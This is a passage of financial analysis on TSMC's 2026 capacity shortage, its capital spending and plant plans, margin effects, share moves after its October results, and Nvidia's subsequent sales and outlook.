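Because N3 wafers need more lithography, a line converted from N5 to N3 probably makes fewer wafers than it did before. TSMC also gives up the line's N5 output, which makes sense only if N3 wafers are worth more to it or N5 customers are moving to N3 anyway.

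TSMC also shifts work among N7, N5 and N3. It hasn't explained the details, but a wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and many of them don't need the newest machines. An N7 line with spare capacity can presumably take over some of the less demanding steps for a newer node, leaving the scarce machines free for the steps that only they can do. Idle N7 capacity, which was a burden on the company in 2023, had become useful by 2026.

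The third method is to process more wafers on each machine, for example by shortening the pauses between wafers or installing upgrades like those ASML was selling in large numbers.

Third-quarter sales are consistent with all this. If each node's revenue is estimated from its share of wafer revenue, N3 grew by about 28% from the second quarter while N5 was roughly flat:

| Node | Q2 2026, US$ billion | Q3 2026, US$ billion | Change |
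| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N3 | 12.1 | 15.4 | +28% |
| N5 | 13.3 | 13.1 | −1% |
| N7 | 4.4 | 4.7 | +6% |

The additional N3 factories were not due to open before 2027, so nearly all of the N3 increase must have come from existing plants. Higher prices may account for part of the increase. These estimates treat all of TSMC's revenue as wafer revenue, and rounding alone could turn the small fall in N5 into a small rise.

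These methods can't replace new factories for long. TSMC can convert an N5 line only once, and it still has N5 customers to supply.

### What the shortage means for buyers

TSMC doesn't publish its rules for deciding who gets less when it can't fill every order. Its emphasis on planning capacity years ahead suggests an advantage for customers who commit early and have forecast their needs accurately, which is easier for large customers. AsiaAI.FYI expected supply to stay tight well into 2027 and smaller companies to find it harder to get capacity as the big cloud companies and Broadcom took up more of it.

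This may be why cloud companies have begun to approach TSMC directly instead of relying on chip designers to do so. A company that plans to open a data centre in 2028 wants to know that somebody has reserved the wafers for its chips.

The shortage also gives TSMC more power over prices. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that supply-chain sources saw the company's increasingly open assertion of that power as the more important message of the October call. Wei put it more gently, saying that chips would account for a growing share of the value in the global supply chain, which would give TSMC and its customers more opportunities to capture that value.

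Demand exceeds TSMC's capacity at its current prices, and TSMC could shorten the queue by charging more. The queue suggests that some customers would pay more, and that the shortage is partly a result of TSMC's pricing. A moderate price increase would probably not deter many accelerator designers, because wafers are a small part of what a cloud company pays for a working accelerator. It would affect makers of cheap phones and PCs much more.

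TSMC has reasons to limit price increases. Customers who plan their products around its factories for years would resent a sudden rise, and very high prices would give them a reason to help Samsung or Intel catch up. Wei said in October that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others, but customers it turns away for lack of capacity also have a reason to talk to those rivals.

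## New factories and capital spending

TSMC is responding to the shortage mainly by building more factories. It plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, about 50% more than the $40.9 billion it spent in 2025. Most of the new factories will not produce chips before 2028, so TSMC is committing the money before customers have placed most of the orders for those chips.

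### How the 2026 budget grew

| Date | Budget for 2026 | Midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 January | $52–56 billion | $54 billion |
| 16 April | near the top of the January range | – |
| 16 July | $60–64 billion | $62 billion |
| 15 October | $60–64 billion, unchanged | $62 billion |

TSMC's January budget was already above the $48 billion to $50 billion that analysts had expected, according to Dolphin Research's *TSM (Trans)* (2026). TSMC said it chose the higher figure after talks with its customers and the cloud companies. In April it kept the budget range but expected to spend near the top of it, because it was trying to get machines delivered sooner.

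In July an analyst asked Wei what had changed in six months. Wei gave rising demand as the main reason and inflation as another, since TSMC was now paying more for its machines, according to LSEG's transcript. Earlier in the call, when another analyst asked whether more expensive equipment was behind the increase, Wei had said it was "all AI related, everything". TSMC didn't say how much of the increase came from prices. If everything it bought cost 5% more than planned in January, higher prices would account for $2.7 billion of the $8 billion increase at the midpoint, and that $2.7 billion would add no capacity.

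TSMC planned to put 70 to 80% of the July budget, or $42 billion to $51 billion, into advanced process technologies. About 10% was for specialty technologies such as image sensors, and the remaining 10 to 20% was for packaging, testing, mask making and other items. Packaging and testing had accounted for 8% of spending in 2024 and about 10% in 2025, according to Dolphin Research. Wei said TSMC moved money to wherever the bottleneck was, and that it had recently run short of testing machines because some customers' products needed more testing.

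In August, TSMC approved a capital budget of about $29.44 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC approves US$29.44 billion capital budget for expansion* (2026). TSMC's board authorises projects in instalments through the year, and the company may pay for them over several years. The $60–64 billion annual budget is a forecast of what TSMC will spend by December, so the two figures should not be added together.

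### What TSMC said about later years

On 15 October TSMC left its 2026 capital budget unchanged from July (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). Wei told analysts the same afternoon that TSMC was increasing its capital spending, which was also correct because spending in 2026 was far above the 2025 level.

TSMC also said that its spending from 2026 to 2028 would be significantly higher in total than in the previous three years, according to 张's transcript. It gave no figure for 2027 and said it was too early for one. The three-year promise is weaker than it sounds. TSMC spent about $101 billion from 2023 to 2025. If it spends $62 billion in 2026, it could halve its budget to $31 billion in each of the next two years and still exceed that total by 23%:

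62 + 31 + 31 = $124 billion

In July Wendell Huang had already said that the three-year total would be "even more significantly higher" than TSMC had indicated before. On the same call, Wei told analysts they could bet that the budget would continue to increase.

Analysts do expect a large increase in 2027. 张 cites Bloomberg for an average estimate of $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. The average had been rising steadily, and investors had come to treat it as an early indicator for the whole chip industry. A comparison with TSMC's sales makes these sums look less extreme:

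| Year | Capital spending, US$ billion | Revenue, US$ billion | Spending as a share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 30.0 | 56.8 | 53% |
| 2022 | 36.3 | 75.9 | 48% |
| 2023 | 30.4 | 69.3 | 44% |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 90.1 | 33% |
| 2025 | 40.9 | 122.4 | 33% |
| 2026, at the forecast midpoints | 62 | 176 | 35% |

TSMC spent a much larger share of its revenue on capital investment during the last shortage. If quarterly sales merely stayed at the midpoint of the fourth-quarter forecast throughout 2027, the average capital spending estimate of $75 billion would be 35% of revenue, the same as in 2026, and the UBS estimate would be 42%. The share is reassuring only if sales hold up. In 2023 it was still 44% even though TSMC had cut its spending, partly because revenue had fallen.

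### What the budget implies for the fourth quarter

TSMC spent $11.1 billion in the first quarter, $15.7 billion in the second and $13.8 billion in the third:

11.1 + 15.7 + 13.8 = $40.6 billion

To stay within its unchanged budget range, TSMC had to spend between $19.4 billion and $23.4 billion from October to December. Even the bottom of that range is 41% more than it spent in the third quarter and 24% more than in the second.

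TSMC could miss its spending range without changing its plans, because the timing depends on when suppliers deliver. In July Huang said he foresaw no bottlenecks to the expansion, but by October he was describing machine supplies as tight. That may also be why TSMC didn't raise the budget again along with its sales forecast, since a larger budget would be of little use this year if the additional machines didn't arrive until next year. If spending for the year is slightly below $60 billion, late deliveries would be a more likely explanation than weaker demand.

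Money is less of an obstacle to TSMC's expansion. In the first nine months of 2026, its operations brought in about NT$2,402 billion in cash, and it spent NT$1,290 billion, or 54% of that, on capital projects. It ended September with $126 billion in cash and securities, $16 billion more than in June. Unlike the AI companies that buy chips on credit, TSMC can pay for its expansion out of current sales, so the higher interest rates of the autumn affected its plans mainly through its customers.

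### What TSMC is building

The main advanced plants and technologies with a published start date are:

| Location | Technology | Start of volume production |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tainan, Taiwan | N3 | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second plant | N3 | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional plant | N3 | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second plant | N3 | 2028 |
| – | A14 | 2028, after trial production from 2027 |

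TSMC announced the additional Tainan plant on 15 October. It had already planned the other three N3 plants by April, when it expected the second Arizona plant to start in the second half of 2027. By October it had narrowed the start to the third quarter, which it called slightly ahead of schedule.

N2 capacity is expected to double in 2027 as TSMC expands in several stages at Hsinchu and Kaohsiung in Taiwan. In July a Goldman Sachs analyst cited an earlier TSMC chart that showed this capacity growing by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. Wei replied that the figure was now higher. At 70% a year, capacity would be 2.9 times as large after two years. If it doubles in 2027, it would need to grow only another 45% in 2028 to reach the same level.

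TSMC said in April that it starts its newest node in Taiwan because the engineers need to work closely with its research teams there. Plants abroad generally get technology that already works, which is why Arizona and Japan are getting N3 while Taiwan expands N2. Arizona will move on to N2 and newer nodes later. According to Statementdog's summary of the January call, TSMC had bought a second piece of land in Arizona and expected the United States to eventually have a significant share of its N2 capacity, though Taiwan would remain the main base.

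In July TSMC added $100 billion to its investment plan for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. The addition would probably pay for four or more plants, including packaging plants. The new total is more than four times TSMC's entire budget for 2026, and it has no timetable. When two analysts asked for one, Wei said the schedule depended on the market and on customers' demand. The $265 billion is best understood as an upper limit on what TSMC will spend under the plan.

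Reports disagree on the total number of plants. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* and 张's article both give nearly 25, but the transcript below 张's article gives nearly 20, as do NOWnews and 台灣大紀元's *台積電全球近20座廠建置中* (2026). The lower number is almost certainly right, because Wei broke it down into 13 plants in Taiwan and 5 or 6 overseas, which makes 18 or 19. Some of these are packaging plants rather than wafer factories, and TSMC will build the 13 in Taiwan over several years.

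TSMC is also looking beyond Arizona to Texas, where it has sent teams to assess sites, Wei said on 15 October. He said it was also in talks about possibly using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's chip factory project in the state (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab*, 2026). The talks could lead to various forms of cooperation, but Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run the plant. TSMC had been less receptive in April, when its message to Musk was that there are no shortcuts in building factories (Nenni, *TSMC to Elon Musk*, 2026). Neither a TSMC site in Texas nor cooperation with Terafab had a budget or a date.

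Some of the money goes into older technology, in Japan for image sensors and in Germany for car and industrial chips. In Taiwan, TSMC is winding down two old plants that use small wafers and reusing their space. It is also putting off buying ASML's High-NA machines, an expensive newer generation of EUV machines that can print finer patterns. Wei said TSMC would start using them in 2030, when he expected the technology to be mature and cheap enough for volume production. An analyst suggested that this put TSMC behind some competitors, but Wei disagreed, saying that TSMC could still offer customers the most advanced technology without the machines.

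### Why the money adds few chips before 2028

In April, Wei said that a factory takes two to three years to build and another two to three to reach full production, according to techsoda in *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. A factory started in October 2026 would open between late 2028 and late 2029 and reach full production between late 2030 and late 2032.

The building for the second Arizona plant was complete by April 2026, but volume production will not begin until July 2027 at the earliest. In between, TSMC has to install the machines, connect them to power, gases and chemicals, and adjust hundreds of production steps until enough of the chips work. The additional plant in Tainan should be quicker, with less than two years between its announcement and production. TSMC already has a large group of factories in the same science park, which presumably helps.

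Machines bought in 2026 for N2 plants that already have a building can add output in 2027, as can converted N5 lines and upgrades to existing equipment. But a new building that TSMC pays for in 2026 adds nothing to the supply of accelerators that year and almost nothing in 2027. The chips sold in the record third quarter came from factories and machines that TSMC had mostly paid for in earlier years, when its annual capital spending was roughly half to two-thirds of the 2026 budget.

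The cost reduces TSMC's profit after a similar delay. A company spreads the price of a machine over its expected life, starting when the machine goes into use, rather than deducting it all in the year of purchase. The yearly charge is called depreciation. TSMC depreciates most machines over about five years and buildings over a much longer period. A $100 million machine therefore adds about $20 million a year to the cost of making chips, whether or not it runs.

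Suppose that $50 billion of the 2026 budget goes on machines. Once all of them are in use, depreciation on them will come to $10 billion a year:

50 ÷ 5 = $10 billion

That would be almost 5% of revenue if sales stayed at the fourth-quarter rate. The net increase should be smaller, because the machines TSMC bought in 2021 and 2022 will be fully depreciated at about the same time. TSMC spent $30 billion to $36 billion a year then, so the end of those older charges might offset roughly half of the new one.

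Machines usually keep working after the fifth year, and the chips they make from then on carry no depreciation. Huang said in April that a node's gross margin is generally very high by that stage. N3 started production in late 2022, and TSMC expected its margin to pass the company average only in the second half of 2026. Some N3 machines will be fully depreciated in 2027, but the four new N3 plants will add new machines at the same time, so N3's overall margin will probably rise more slowly than it would have without them.

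### The cost of plants outside Taiwan

On the October call, TSMC estimated that the start-up of its overseas plants would reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, slightly less than the 2 to 3 points it had forecast for the early stage. It attributed the smaller reduction to its larger scale and to cost savings. TSMC expects the reduction to grow to between 3 and 4 points over the next few years as more plants open in the United States.

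Two percentage points of gross margin on 2026 revenue equal about $3.5 billion in gross profit. If annual revenue were $213 billion, four times the midpoint of the fourth-quarter forecast, 3 to 4 points would equal $6.4 billion to $8.5 billion.

Overseas plants can dilute TSMC's margin more even as they become more efficient, because the dilution depends on their share of revenue as well as on how far their margin lags. Suppose they bring in 5% of revenue at a margin 40 points below the rest of the company. They then lower the overall margin by 2 points (0.05 × 40). If their share grows to 12% while the gap narrows to 30 points, they lower it by 3.6 points (0.12 × 30).

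TSMC can ask customers to pay for the difference, since its wafer prices already depend partly on location. Charging more protects profit better than it protects the margin. Take a wafer that costs $34 to make in Taiwan and sells for $100, a gross margin of 66%. Suppose that it costs 30% more to make in Arizona:

| | Cost | Price | Gross profit | Gross margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | $34 | $100 | $66 | 66% |
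| Arizona, same price | $44 | $100 | $56 | 56% |
| Arizona, customer pays the extra cost | $44 | $110 | $66 | 60% |
| Arizona, same margin as Taiwan | $44 | $130 | $86 | 66% |

In the third row, TSMC earns the same amount per wafer as it does in Taiwan, yet its gross margin falls by 6 points. To keep its margin as well, it would have to charge 30% more. So the forecast dilution doesn't show how much of the extra cost TSMC bears itself. The share could be large or fairly small, depending on prices that TSMC doesn't publish.

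Sunny Lin, an analyst at UBS, thought the additional $100 billion for Arizona was important for securing TSMC's American business. Customers based in North America provide nearly four-fifths of its revenue, and some of them presumably want a source of chips outside Taiwan as insurance, even at a higher price.

### If demand falls after the plants are built

TSMC's biggest risk is that the new plants open into a market that has stopped growing, which would leave it with the depreciation but not the expected sales. A simplified model shows how much this could reduce profit.

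In a hypothetical year, TSMC earns revenue of 100 and spends 34 on making chips, for a gross margin of 66%. Fixed costs, mainly depreciation but also staff and upkeep, make up 20 of the 34. The other 14 covers costs that rise and fall with output, such as materials and energy. TSMC then expands its capacity by a quarter, which raises its fixed costs to 25. The table shows the results at four levels of demand.

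| Demand after the expansion | Revenue | Fixed costs | Other costs | Gross profit | Gross margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fills the new plants | 125 | 25 | 17.5 | 82.5 | 66% |
| Stays where it was | 100 | 25 | 14 | 61 | 61% |
| Falls by 22% | 78 | 25 | 10.9 | 42.1 | 54% |
| Falls by half | 50 | 25 | 7 | 18 | 36% |

In the model, a 22% drop in sales, as in the last downturn, reduces gross profit by 36% and lowers the gross margin from 66% to 54%. Without the new plants, the margin would fall only to 60%, so the expansion accounts for about half of the decline.

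The actual margin could be lower. When wafer shipments fell in 2023, TSMC's production costs still rose slightly, from about $30.7 billion to $31.6 billion, partly because it was starting N3. If other costs in the model stayed at 14 instead of falling with output, the margin in the third row would be 50%. The model also leaves out the overseas plants. In a slump, TSMC would want to concentrate production in its cheaper Taiwanese factories, but its promises in the United States might make it awkward to leave Arizona idle.

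Idle AI capacity would also be hard to fill with other work. Phones are the next-largest market for advanced chips, but they bring in less than a third as much revenue as high-performance computing. In July, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research asked whether TSMC's growing dependence on its five largest customers was a risk. Wei said it wasn't a concern because many new companies were entering the AI industry. Those companies would help if one large customer lost ground to them, but much less if they and the large customers all depended on the same boom and lenders.

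Cash would hold up better than profit, because depreciation is a charge for money TSMC has already spent and the company can cut new spending quickly. In October 2022, it cut that year's budget from at least $40 billion to about $36 billion. It can also finish a building and wait to equip it, which defers most of the cost, since the machines in an advanced factory cost far more than the building. The plants without a timetable, including many of those planned for Arizona, are the easiest to postpone.

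### Why TSMC builds anyway

Every quarter, TSMC says in nearly the same words that higher capital spending always goes with greater opportunities for growth in later years. This has not always held in the short run. TSMC spent a record $36.3 billion in 2022, and its revenue fell by 9% the next year. The claim holds up much better over a longer period. TSMC spent about $101 billion from 2023 to 2025, and at the midpoint of its forecast, revenue in 2026 will be about $107 billion higher than in 2023. This comparison overstates the return on the investment, because some factories stood partly idle in 2023 and prices have risen since. Even so, extra annual sales anywhere near that amount would leave room for some poor investments.

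High margins strengthen the argument. In the model above, the new plants bring in 25 of revenue when full and use 3.5 of materials and energy, which leaves 21.5 to cover fixed costs of 5. They would break even at less than a quarter of their capacity:

5 ÷ 21.5 = 23%

New plants cost more than the average existing one, because TSMC has already paid off many of its older machines. If the fixed costs were 10 instead of 5, the new plants would still break even at 47%. The true threshold is higher, since the calculation ignores research, tax and the return that shareholders expect. But it explains why a foundry with a gross margin of 66% might sensibly build plants that it isn't certain to fill, a risk that a foundry with thin margins could not take.

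Building too little capacity carries risks that don't appear in TSMC's accounts, including the loss of customers to competitors. In July Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan suggested that a market leader shouldn't want to be short of supply for very long, and Wei agreed that TSMC considers its competitors whenever it plans capacity. Moving designs to Samsung or Intel takes a customer about five years, so one that left would not return as soon as TSMC had room. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked whether competitors might take more of the EUV machines that ASML was planning to make for 2028. While those machines are scarce, TSMC's purchases leave fewer for its rivals.

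Outsiders should be careful about treating TSMC's budget as a forecast of AI demand, because a company that fears losing customers more than it fears idle machines will build for more demand than it thinks most likely. At TSMC's shareholders' meeting in June, a shareholder asked when capital spending would level off and which market signals would lead management to cut it. TechNews reported that Wei said he wasn't sure when it would level off, but that forecasts from customers and their own customers made him highly confident about the next few years. Those forecasts come from the companies that would benefit most if TSMC built too much, because spare capacity would bring them shorter waits and probably lower prices.

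## Mid-October to early December 2026: what followed

Chip shares kept falling after TSMC's results. TSMC's own shares dropped in New York on 15 October and in Taipei the next day, and by 2 November the Taiwanese market was more than 4% lower than on the day of the results. News about orders was much better. TSMC's October sales were its highest for any month, and in November Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the following year. Investors still worried, mostly about whether AI companies could pay for chips in 2027 and later.

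### TSMC's shares after the results

New York had the first full trading session after TSMC's call with analysts. About 25 minutes after the opening, TSMC's shares were down 5.2% at $407.60, according to 每日经济新闻's *台积电股价下跌5.2%，报407.6美元/股，总市值报2.11万亿美元* (2026). 自由時報's *台積電法說變法會？ADR大暴跌 輝達、AMD臉綠* (2026) also reported falls in Nvidia, AMD and the memory maker Micron. By the close, the drop in TSMC's shares had narrowed to about 2%.

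*TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff* (Deutscher, 2026) traces the selling to a post on X about CoreWeave's debts. On 14 October investors began selling shares in companies that rent out AI computing power, and then in their hardware suppliers. Chip shares recovered part of the loss after Jensen Huang told Bloomberg that CoreWeave's cost of capital was falling, though Huang was not a neutral judge, since CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips. On the day TSMC reported its record quarter, news about one indebted chip buyer affected its shares more than its own results did.

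ntv's *Techwerte kommen von Tagestiefs zurück* (2026) gives a slightly different cause, saying that investors expected interest rates to rise and had therefore started to look at AI companies' debts. Yet the yield on two-year US government bonds was about 0.1 percentage points lower on the day when TSMC's shares were down 5%. Investors were probably more worried that particular borrowers might fail than about interest rates in general.

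In Taipei, TSMC closed at NT$2,420 on 16 October, down 0.82%, according to 卡優新聞網's *今日台股》台積電法說會後軟腳！跌20元收2420元 台股終場上漲141點、站回4.7萬點* (2026). The NT$20 fall took about 160 points off the Taiex, but other shares added about 300, and the index closed up 141. At a book launch that day, Wei said that the shares really had fallen after the earnings call and that he wasn't in a very good mood, as 林 (2026) reported in *台積電魏哲家：法說會後股價真的跌了 心情不太好*.

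| Close | TSMC, NT$ | Taiex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 October | 2,440 | 46,970 |
| 16 October | 2,420 | 47,111 |
| 19 October | 2,420 | 46,822 |
| 20 October | 2,405 | 46,293 |
| Change over the three sessions | −1.4% | −1.4% |

TSMC's shares fell by about 1.4%, the same percentage as the Taiex, which suggests that the results did not reassure investors about TSMC in particular. TSMC makes up about two-fifths of the index, which pulls the two figures together, but the other shares in it also fell by about 1.4%.

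The results may have helped a little on 19 October. The Taiex fell by more than 900 points before closing only 289 points lower, 吳 (2026) reported in *台股跌289點收46822點守住季線 台積電平盤作收*. *Taiwan shares end lower but fall limited as tech stocks rally late* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) attributes the recovery to late buying of TSMC and other large technology stocks. The buyers may have thought TSMC was cheap after such a fall, given its order book. Any such effect was gone by the next day, when TSMC fell NT$15 even though US technology shares had risen overnight (吳, 2026, *美股反彈救不了！台股終場跌529點失守4萬6300點 台積電跌15元*).

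### Chip shares in New York and Seoul

By 16 October the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index had fallen for eight sessions in a row, the last two after TSMC's results. The technology-heavy Nasdaq lost 2.15% that day. CoreWeave and Broadcom were among the shares that fell, and a jump in the oil price added to the selling, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street tumbles as worries about AI trade and high oil prices* (2026). Chip shares rebounded on 19 October and the Nasdaq rose 1.1%.

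Memory makers had much further to recover. Over seven sessions from 6 October, Samsung's shares fell 23.9% and those of SK Hynix 31.5%, as Lee (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK hynix sell-off excessive as memory outlook stays strong*. A share that loses 31.5% has to rise 46% to get back to where it was:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.315) = 1.46

Both shares rebounded on 16 October, and the Kospi gained 2.05%. The rise may not have been a response to TSMC. The Korea Times' *Seoul stocks rebound over 2% on eased chip rout, Fed bets* (2026) attributes it to bargain hunting and to optimistic remarks about the US economy and AI by Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve. Some rebound was likely anyway after seven days of losses.

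The recovery did not last. Seoul shares fell steeply on 20 October and rose by more than 3% the next day, when worries about AI spending eased, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul stocks rebound over 3% on eased AI spending woes* (2026). The Kospi rose more sharply on 28 October, gaining 6.63% to reach 6,012.44 after SK Hynix published its results. That rise implies a close of about 5,639 the day before, slightly below the index's level on 16 October.

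SK Hynix's third-quarter sales were 104.6 trillion won, about $78 billion at that day's exchange rate. *SK hynix eases AI peak fears, pushing KOSPI above 6,000* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company said customers had effectively booked all its capacity for ordinary and high-bandwidth memory, and that it expected shortages until 2030. This is the best example of a company's results calming fears about AI demand, though the company wasn't TSMC. Even this evidence is mixed, because SK Hynix also announced that it would return 100 trillion won to shareholders, which would have raised the share price whatever investors thought about AI.

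The calm did not extend to Taipei. On 2 November the Taiex closed at 44,920, which was 4.4% lower than on 15 October.

### The arguments of the reassured and the worried

Several foreign brokers raised their target prices for TSMC after the October call, according to *焦點股》台積電：法說後外資喊買 平盤撐場* (林, 2026). A target price is what an analyst thinks a share will be worth, usually in a year. The brokers had good reason to raise theirs, since TSMC had just forecast fourth-quarter sales about 6% above the average estimate and said demand still exceeded supply.

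Analysts in Seoul made a similar case for memory makers, attributing the sell-off to weak confidence and a lack of buyers rather than a decline in the business. SK Securities noted that while share prices fell, analysts were raising their profit forecasts for 2027 because the memory shortage might deepen and prices for high-bandwidth memory might rise. If a share costs ten times next year's expected profit, a 31.5% fall in its price and a 10% rise in the profit forecast would bring it down to 6.2 times expected profit, which is a bargain if the forecast is right.

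Less confident investors doubted that. They feared that higher interest rates would curb investment in AI data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq climbs as US chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026), and they sold chipmakers and data-centre operators in particular. Profit forecasts for 2027 rest largely on customers' plans, so higher forecasts do little to reassure anyone who thinks the customers may be unable to pay for those plans. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as tech shares slide* (2026) linked the 2.6% fall in the Philadelphia index on 12 October to Hock Tan's warning on this point, which nothing in TSMC's results contradicted.

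The worried investors also had incomplete evidence. They could point to CoreWeave's borrowing costs but not to a drop in sales at TSMC, SK Hynix or Nvidia. They were worried about orders that customers would place in 2027 or later, so neither side could prove much with current sales.

Taiwan's development minister, Yeh Chun-hsien, tried to answer both worries on 2 November by saying that hardware makers had orders through 2027 and enough financing. His point about orders is useful if the orders are firm, but his point about financing doesn't address the worry about the finances of the hardware makers' customers.

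### Record sales in October

TSMC's October sales were NT$586.89 billion, 59.7% more than a year earlier and 14.7% more than in September, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC's October Sales Hit Record NT$586.89 Billion, Up 59.7% From 2025* (2026). The previous monthly record, set in August, was NT$514.81 billion. Analysts attributed the increase to AI demand and larger shipments of N2 chips. Phones also use N2 chips, so October's record was not due only to AI demand.

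TSMC's guidance for the fourth quarter comes to NT$1,663 billion to NT$1,727 billion at its assumed exchange rate of 31.8. After subtracting October's sales, we can work out what November and December must average to reach the bottom and the top of that range:

(1,663 − 587) ÷ 2 = NT$538 billion

(1,727 − 587) ÷ 2 = NT$570 billion

Sales could therefore fall 3% to 8% from October's level and still end up within the range. This margin may overstate TSMC's lead over its forecast, because the forecast is in US dollars and the Taiwan dollar had weakened. The exchange rate was about 32.4 to the US dollar on 16 October, judging by the conversion in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares close up 0.3%* (2026). Three days later the central bank was considering intervention to support the currency. EconoTimes' conversion of the October sales implies a rate of about 32.95 by 10 November.

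With a weaker Taiwan dollar, TSMC needs more of them to reach the same sum in US dollars:

| Average rate in the quarter, NT$ per US$ | Guidance range, NT$ billion | Average needed in November and December, NT$ billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31.80, assumed by TSMC | 1,663–1,727 | 538–570 |
| 32.40, as in mid-October | 1,695–1,759 | 554–586 |
| 32.95, as on 10 November | 1,723–1,789 | 568–601 |

At an exchange rate of NT$32.95 to the US dollar, October's sales were worth $17.81 billion. Three such months would bring in $53.4 billion, almost exactly the midpoint of the guidance. So in US dollars, the currency TSMC uses for its forecast, October was a good month but roughly in line with the company's plan.

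A single month is also a poor guide to a whole quarter. October accounted for 35% of sales in the fourth quarter of 2025, while July accounted for only 31% in the third quarter of 2026. If October 2026 accounts for 35% of its quarter, revenue will be about $51 billion at an exchange rate of NT$32.95 to the US dollar, which is below the guidance range. A 31% share would mean about $57 billion, well above the range. TSMC's record of reaching its forecasts makes the lower figure unlikely, but October's sales alone don't rule it out.

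TSMC's November sales figure was not due until about 10 December. Year-on-year growth in November and December is likely to be large, partly because sales in those months of 2025 averaged only about NT$339 billion, less than in October 2025. At the midpoint of the guidance and an exchange rate of NT$31.8 to the US dollar, sales in the last two months of 2026 would be 63% higher than a year earlier. At NT$32.95, they would be 72% higher even if TSMC sold no more chips.

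The exchange rate could affect the results in January too. If the Taiwan dollar averaged 32.95 to the US dollar in the fourth quarter, TSMC's revenue at the midpoint of its guidance would be 68% higher than a year earlier in NT$, but 58% higher in US dollars. Gross margin would be about 1.4 percentage points higher than at TSMC's assumed rate, assuming a 1% move in the exchange rate changes it by 0.4 points. A margin above 67% would therefore not necessarily mean that N2 production was going better than planned.

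The October figure rules out a sudden stop in deliveries, but it can't show how customers responded to the October sell-off. Most of the wafers TSMC sold that month had been in its factories since the summer.

### What Nvidia sold, and to whom

NVIDIA reported on 17 November that its revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier and 20% from the previous quarter. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of this, up 110%.

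Nvidia's sales grew faster than TSMC's high-performance computing revenue, which rose about 68% over a similar period. Nvidia increasingly sells complete racks with memory and networking, so its revenue can grow faster than the number of chips inside them, and its sales growth doesn't mean it received twice as many wafers. TSMC's category also includes PC processors, for which demand was weak.

The breakdown by customer says more about the financing problem. Nvidia's sales to hyperscale customers, the largest cloud and internet companies, were $60.1 billion. The rest of its data-centre revenue, $47.5 billion, came from AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses, and was up 195%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These growth rates allow an estimate of the sales to each group a year earlier:

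| Customers | Year earlier, US$ billion | Latest quarter, US$ billion | Growth | Share of the increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperscale | about 35 | 60.1 | about 71% | 44% |
| AI clouds, industry and other businesses | about 16 | 47.5 | 195% | 56% |
| All data centres | about 51 | 107.6 | 110% | 100% |

Growth of about 71% among the hyperscale customers is strong evidence that the companies best able to pay were still buying many more chips. It's more direct evidence than their capital spending plans, which also cover buildings and power equipment and which they can change before spending the money.

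But more than half of the growth came from the other group, which includes AI clouds such as CoreWeave, whose bonds were yielding 15% in October. If this group had bought no more than it did a year earlier, data-centre sales would have grown by only 49%. Not all of these customers rely on debt, and some are large industrial companies with plenty of cash. If lenders withdrew, though, Nvidia would lose sales in the part of its business that had grown fastest.

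If Epoch AI's 12-week lag is about right, the chips Nvidia sold between late July and late October came from wafers TSMC made between May and early August. Nvidia's results therefore confirm only that buyers took the chips from TSMC's second quarter and the start of its third. Chips from the rest of the record third quarter would appear mostly in Nvidia's next results.

### Nvidia's outlook

Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for its next quarter. This is 12% more than in the quarter just ended, but most of the increase is because the next quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13.

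| Quarter ending | Revenue, US$ billion | Weeks | Revenue per week, US$ billion | Change in weekly revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2026 | 96.2 | 13 | 7.4 | – |
| October 2026 | 115.8 | 13 | 8.9 | +20% |
| January 2027, forecast | 130.0 | 14 | 9.3 | +4% |

Even at the top of the range, weekly revenue would rise by only about 7%. Nvidia may forecast as cautiously as TSMC does, and the outlook assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China. But the $130 billion includes an extra week, so it is probably not a sign of unbroken rapid growth.

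Nvidia raised its forecast for revenue growth in fiscal 2028 (February 2027 to January 2028) from about 70% to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Nvidia attributed the increase to rising demand and greater support from its suppliers. The supplier support suggests that the earlier forecast partly reflected how many chips and other parts Nvidia expected to get.

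Growth of 75% would require weekly sales far above the $9.3 billion forecast for the January quarter. If Nvidia's revenue has risen in every recent quarter, its fiscal 2027 revenue will be between $399 billion and $438 billion at the midpoint of its forecast. Adding 75% gives $698 billion to $767 billion for fiscal 2028, or $13 billion to $15 billion a week. Nvidia therefore expected the slow growth in the January quarter to be temporary.

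Its purchase commitments make this forecast more credible. The value of supplies that Nvidia had promised to buy rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. Everything it sold in the October quarter cost about $29 billion to supply, based on its gross margin of 74.8%, so the commitments equal more than three years of supplies at that rate:

390 ÷ 29.2 = 13.4 quarters

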